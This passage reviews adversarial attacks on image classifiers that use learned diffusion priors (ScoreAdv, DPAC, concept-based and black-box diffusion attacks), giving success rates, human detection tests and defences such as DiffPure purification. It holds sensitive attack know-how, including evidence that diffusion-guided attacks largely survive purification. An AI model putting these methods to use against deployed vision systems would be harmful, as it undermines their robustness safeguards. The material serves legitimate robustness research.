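Here g is the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and c is the weight on the loss. In one dimension, with a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.01 and (c/T)g equal to 4, the mean moves to 0.54. Estimating the clean image and treating the loss as linear are both approximations, so the images follow the intended product only roughly.

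### What people and classifiers made of the images

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network of the kind Mądry and colleagues introduced. They made 1,800 targeted examples with each method and adjusted the settings so that about 90% kept their original meaning. Five people then named the digits. The table gives percentages. The stAdv attack moves pixels instead of changing their values.

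| Test | PGD | Gaussian prior | stAdv | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People named the original digit | 88.4 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| Success on the network attacked | 25.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 100.0 |
| Success on an ordinary network of the same design | 15.1 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 61.4 |
| Success on an adversarially trained ResNet | 7.2 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Success on a certified network | 10.7 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 39.2 |

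The success rate is 100% because the method discards every sample that fails to fool the network. From the rest, it keeps the samples to which a second classifier gives the highest probability of the original digit, and among these the ones with the lowest energy. The Gaussian version evidently didn't discard failures, since it failed on 70% of its targets. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the learned prior and of selection.

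Success on other networks is more informative, since the method did not select for it. Even the certified network failed on 39.2% of the examples. Its certificate covers only perturbations within a norm ball, not rotated or warped digits, so these failures do not contradict it.

In the experiment, samples drawn from the victim's factor alone had blurred digit shapes when the network was ordinary and clear ones when it was robust, which showed that this factor also affects the image's meaning. Attacking a robust network can therefore leave a faint image of the target digit on top of the original. To reduce this effect, Zhang and colleagues used a margin loss, which stops pushing toward the target label once that label scores highest.

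For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on each of 1,000 photographs and ran an untargeted attack on ResNet50. The rival methods change colours or textures without a norm limit. Participants saw the original and modified images side by side and had ten seconds to pick the one altered by a computer. Participants who could not tell the difference would choose wrongly half the time.

| Attack | Success on ResNet50 | Average success on eight other networks | People chose wrongly |
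|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 55.2% | 16.9% |
| ACE | 91.2% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Learned prior, c = 5 | 84.5% | 51.6% | 31.2% |
| Learned prior, c = 20 | 91.3% | 59.6% | 25.4% |

The learned prior gave the least noticeable images, while NCF gave the most effective ones. Raising c made the attack stronger and easier to see, as expected, since it gives the label gradient more weight. Even for the least noticeable images, people picked out the altered photograph about 69% of the time, so the paper's phrase "minimally detectable" overstates the result. The table includes no norm-bounded attack, so it doesn't show how a small PGD perturbation would have done in the same test.

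### From one image to a concept

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) changes only the distance distribution in the product, so that it covers a set of pictures of the same object, such as one particular corgi in different places and poses, instead of surrounding a single image. The attack on one image is the special case of a set with one member.

A wider prior should overlap more with the images that the classifier assigns to the target, and the paper's first theorem makes this precise. Let p be the victim distribution and let q be a distance distribution proportional to exp(−βD(x, μ)), centred on μ. A smaller β means a wider q. The derivative of the KL divergence between them is

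d KL(p ‖ q)/dβ = (average of D under p) − (average of D under q)

If samples from the victim distribution lie further from the centre on average, the derivative is positive, and widening q brings it closer to p.

A Gaussian example shows how far this goes. Let p have mean 3 and variance 1, and let q have mean 0 and variance σ², with squared distance as D:

| Variance of q | Average D under p | Average D under q | KL(p ‖ q) |
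|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.85 |

Widening helps until the two averages are equal, and then does harm. The paper assumes the condition always holds, because a distance distribution is by definition concentrated near its centre. This assumption is reasonable for one object but would need checking for a very broad concept.

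A second theorem makes the divergence measurable. The victim distribution's normalising constant is unknown, but it cancels when two distance distributions are compared against the same victim. For all 26 objects tested, the estimated divergence was lower with the wide distribution than with one fitted to a single image. For some objects, though, the estimates varied across target labels by more than the average difference. The measurement used KL(q ‖ p), the reverse of the direction in the first theorem, so it supports the general idea but doesn't test that theorem.

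To build each set, the researchers started with five or six photographs of the object and had an image generator produce 30 more, with varied backgrounds and viewpoints. They then attacked ResNet50 with 30 target labels for each object, for a total of 780 cases. When the sampler drew several images, they kept the one for which the classifier ranked the target label highest.

| | One source image | 30 images of the object |
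|---|---|---|
| Success with one sample | 26.0% | 81.4% |
| Success with the best of 5 samples | 50.4% | 96.3% |
| Success with the best of 10 samples | 59.2% | 97.8% |
| People saw the same object (best of 10) | 80.4% | 96.5% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it involves no selection, and there the wider prior more than triples the success rate. The wider prior also helps preserve the object, probably because the sampler no longer has to distort one fixed view to reach the target. An automatic similarity score was lower for the wider prior (0.83) than for the single image (0.86), but it counts a new pose or background as a difference, while the people were asked only whether the item was the same.

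The examples rarely worked on other classifiers. Even with a selection rule that favoured strong examples, at most 2.8% made another ResNet50-era network rank the target first. Zhang and colleagues explain that the product places samples where the prior overlaps with one network's errors, and another network makes different errors. Attacks that transfer better often draw visible parts of the target class, which works on any accurate classifier but gives up the aim of keeping the original object.

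### Is a newly generated image still a perturbation?

When the prior covers 30 images, there is no single source input to subtract from the result, so there is no perturbation in the usual sense for a budget to limit. If the prior instead surrounds one image, that image can be subtracted, but the size of the difference is not very informative when the dog has turned its head.

The image can still be an adversarial example in a looser sense, because the classifier mislabels it although a person can see what it shows. It resembles a difficult test image found by a search that used both the classifier's gradient and a model of real pictures.

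This changes what a success rate means. The source image's correct label usually still applies after a change within a small norm budget, but someone has to check the label of each generated image. Some methods make that check harder. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called NatADiff, whose text prompt names both the true class and the target class. If both objects appear in the image, a classifier that reports the target class is arguably right.

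An untargeted attack also needs a baseline. A classifier gets some ordinary photographs wrong, so some of a generator's images would count as successes even without an attack. The baseline matters much less for the 780 targeted cases, since the classifier would rarely label an unguided picture of a corgi as one randomly chosen class out of a thousand.

### Three recent attacks compared

Several recent methods share the same two-part structure and differ mainly in what fills each part.

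| Attack | Prior | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv (2025) | A diffusion model given the true label, with an optional reference image | The classifier's probability of the target label |
| DPAC (2025) | A diffusion model given the true label | The target label's gradient, minus its part along the prior gradient |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | A diffusion model's reconstruction of the source image | The classifier's reported probabilities, without its gradient |

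Huang and Tang's ScoreAdv uses a prior for a whole class. The diffusion model generates a dog, for example, while the classifier's gradient moves each step toward another label. If the user supplies a reference image, the method blends in that image's most important regions. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for PGD. Examples made for that network fooled nine others 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.8% for PGD. FID, where lower is better, was 44.9 for ScoreAdv and 72.7 for PGD.

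The likelihood in ScoreAdv is handled less consistently than the formula suggests. For attacks on face recognition, Huang and Tang compute the gradient on an estimate of the clean image because, they argue, the model under attack was trained only on clean images. For classifiers they compute it on the noisy image, although the same argument would apply.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, address the damage that a strong label gradient does to image quality. They split the gradient w into a part along the prior's score s and a part at right angles to it, and keep only the second:

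u = w − (w·s / s·s) s

For example, if w is (3, −4), as in the toy classifier, and s is (1, 1), then u is (3.5, −3.5). A short step along u leaves the prior density unchanged to first order and raises the log-odds by 4.95 per unit of length, only slightly less than the 5 for a step along the raw gradient. If w pointed in exactly the opposite direction to s, u would be zero.

Lee and colleagues justify this partly by proving that the KL divergence between guided and unguided runs equals half the average squared length of the steering, summed over the run. This formula weights every direction equally, so it does not by itself favour removing one of them. They also argue that steering along surfaces of equal density need not disturb the distribution. To leave the distribution unchanged, the steering must also avoid bunching samples together or spreading them apart, which the simple projection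 does not ensure. The paper presents the projection as an approximation that keeps computation manageable.

At high guidance strength, DPAC had an FID of 44.9, compared with 69.4 for AdvDiff, an earlier attack that uses the whole gradient. At their best settings, the two methods had FIDs of 33.9 and 34.7. The projection therefore mainly prevents collapse when the label gradient is too strong. Projecting the gradient also departs from the product of two densities, because the result is generally not the gradient of any log-likelihood.

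Chen and colleagues use the classifier's reported probabilities, not its gradient, to judge which small changes to the diffusion model's internal representation raise the probability of the most likely wrong label. Each round of changes must stay within an L∞ limit, so the method still uses a norm, but it applies to that representation rather than to the classifier's input. The denoising steps that follow turn the changes into natural-looking detail.

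Across eleven ImageNet classifiers, this attack lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1% with at most 720 queries per image. The best transfer attack, which relied on images crafted against another network, lowered it to 17.7%. The attack's images had an FID of 59.6, close to the 57.8 of the unmodified photographs and well below the 72.0 of the transfer attack. On four adversarially trained networks, average accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6%. Those networks had learned to resist norm-bounded perturbations, so their training gave little protection against this kind of change.

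One variant adds classifier-free guidance toward the strongest wrong label. It lowered average accuracy further, to 6.1%, but raised FID to 67.4. In a separate test, this guidance alone left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, while the changes based on the classifier's outputs left it with 20.8%. What the diffusion model has learned about a class is evidently of little use for finding a particular classifier's mistakes, so the likelihood has to come from the classifier under attack.

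FID figures from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the images used.

### The same prior in the defender's hands

A defender can use a learned density to clean an input before classifying it. This defence, called purification, searches for a probable clean image close to the received one.

The two-pixel example with a tilted boundary shows why this could work. Real images have x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51, and the classifier's score is (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5). An attacker can change the label of (0.2, 0.5) by raising x₂ to 0.54, which gives a score of 0.1. A purifier with access to the density moves x₂ back to 0.51 or less, so the score falls to −0.2 or below and the classifier gives the correct label again. To keep the wrong label after purification, an attacker would have to move x₁ about halfway to the other class, which is a far larger change.

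PixelDefend, an early defence of this kind, purified images by moving them toward higher density under a generative model. It lost most of its accuracy to Athalye and colleagues' attack. A purifier is part of the classifier from the attacker's point of view, and if its gradient is hard to compute, the defence may only be masking gradients.

DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a diffusion model, adding noise to the received image and then removing it to try to remove the perturbation as well. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 13.9, about eight times that of a perturbation using the full L∞ budget of 8/255. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also erases more of the image, so the model has to fill in detail that might belong to another class.

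Huang and Tang applied DiffPure to examples made against Inception v3:

| Attack | Success before purification | Success after purification |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.2% | 43.0% |
| DiffAttack | 88.5% | 54.4% |
| AdvDiff | 91.4% | 71.0% |
| ScoreAdv | 93.4% | 74.7% |

Purification removed more than half of PGD's successes but only a fifth of ScoreAdv's. This fits the two-pixel example. PGD ignores the density of real images, so its perturbations tend to push images out of the region where the purifier's model assigns high density. ScoreAdv keeps its images where a diffusion model assigns high density, so a purifier with a similar model should change them little. None of these attacks was designed specifically to defeat DiffPure, so an adaptive attack might do better than any of them.

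A generative classifier learns a density p(x | y) for each label and chooses the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). In the example of two classes on a line, it would still assign an input of 10 to the target, but both densities would be tiny, so it could abstain. But its choice of label depends only on the ratio between the densities, so a small error in that ratio near real images can leave it as easy to fool as any other classifier. JEM, for instance, learns a density along with its classifier but has little resistance to AutoAttack.

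Developers could also add images from these attacks to adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, because the defence works only if the developers guess which prior the attacker will choose. They add that training on images too far from the original data usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Approximate densities and untypical modes

A learned prior can be wrong in ways that a norm can't. A norm ball describes acceptable change crudely, but it is easy to see which changes it allows. The probability density that a diffusion model assigns to an image is implicit in the model's weights, and is usually estimated by computing a lower bound on the log-density.

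Fine-tuning adds its own errors. Training on one source image for too long makes the diffusion model collapse, so the 2025 experiments limited this training to about 20 minutes. Training could continue for about eight hours with the larger sets of images. The length of training therefore partly determines how much variation the prior allows.

Optimisation makes such errors matter more. Suppose the model gives too high a density to a few strange images. A random sample would rarely include them, but a search for images with both a high prior density and the target label will favour them if the classifier also wrongly assigns them that label. Giving the label gradient more weight pushes the search harder into regions where the prior is unreliable.

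Even if the model's density were perfect, its most probable image might not look realistic, because in high dimensions the mode can be unlike a typical sample. For example, a picture of grass or fur in which every small detail took its most probable value would be unnaturally smooth.

A MAP attack with a learned prior would move toward such images, which is a reason to sample from the product instead of maximising it. The MNIST experiment used sampling but then kept the lowest-energy candidates, which moves the selection back toward the mode.
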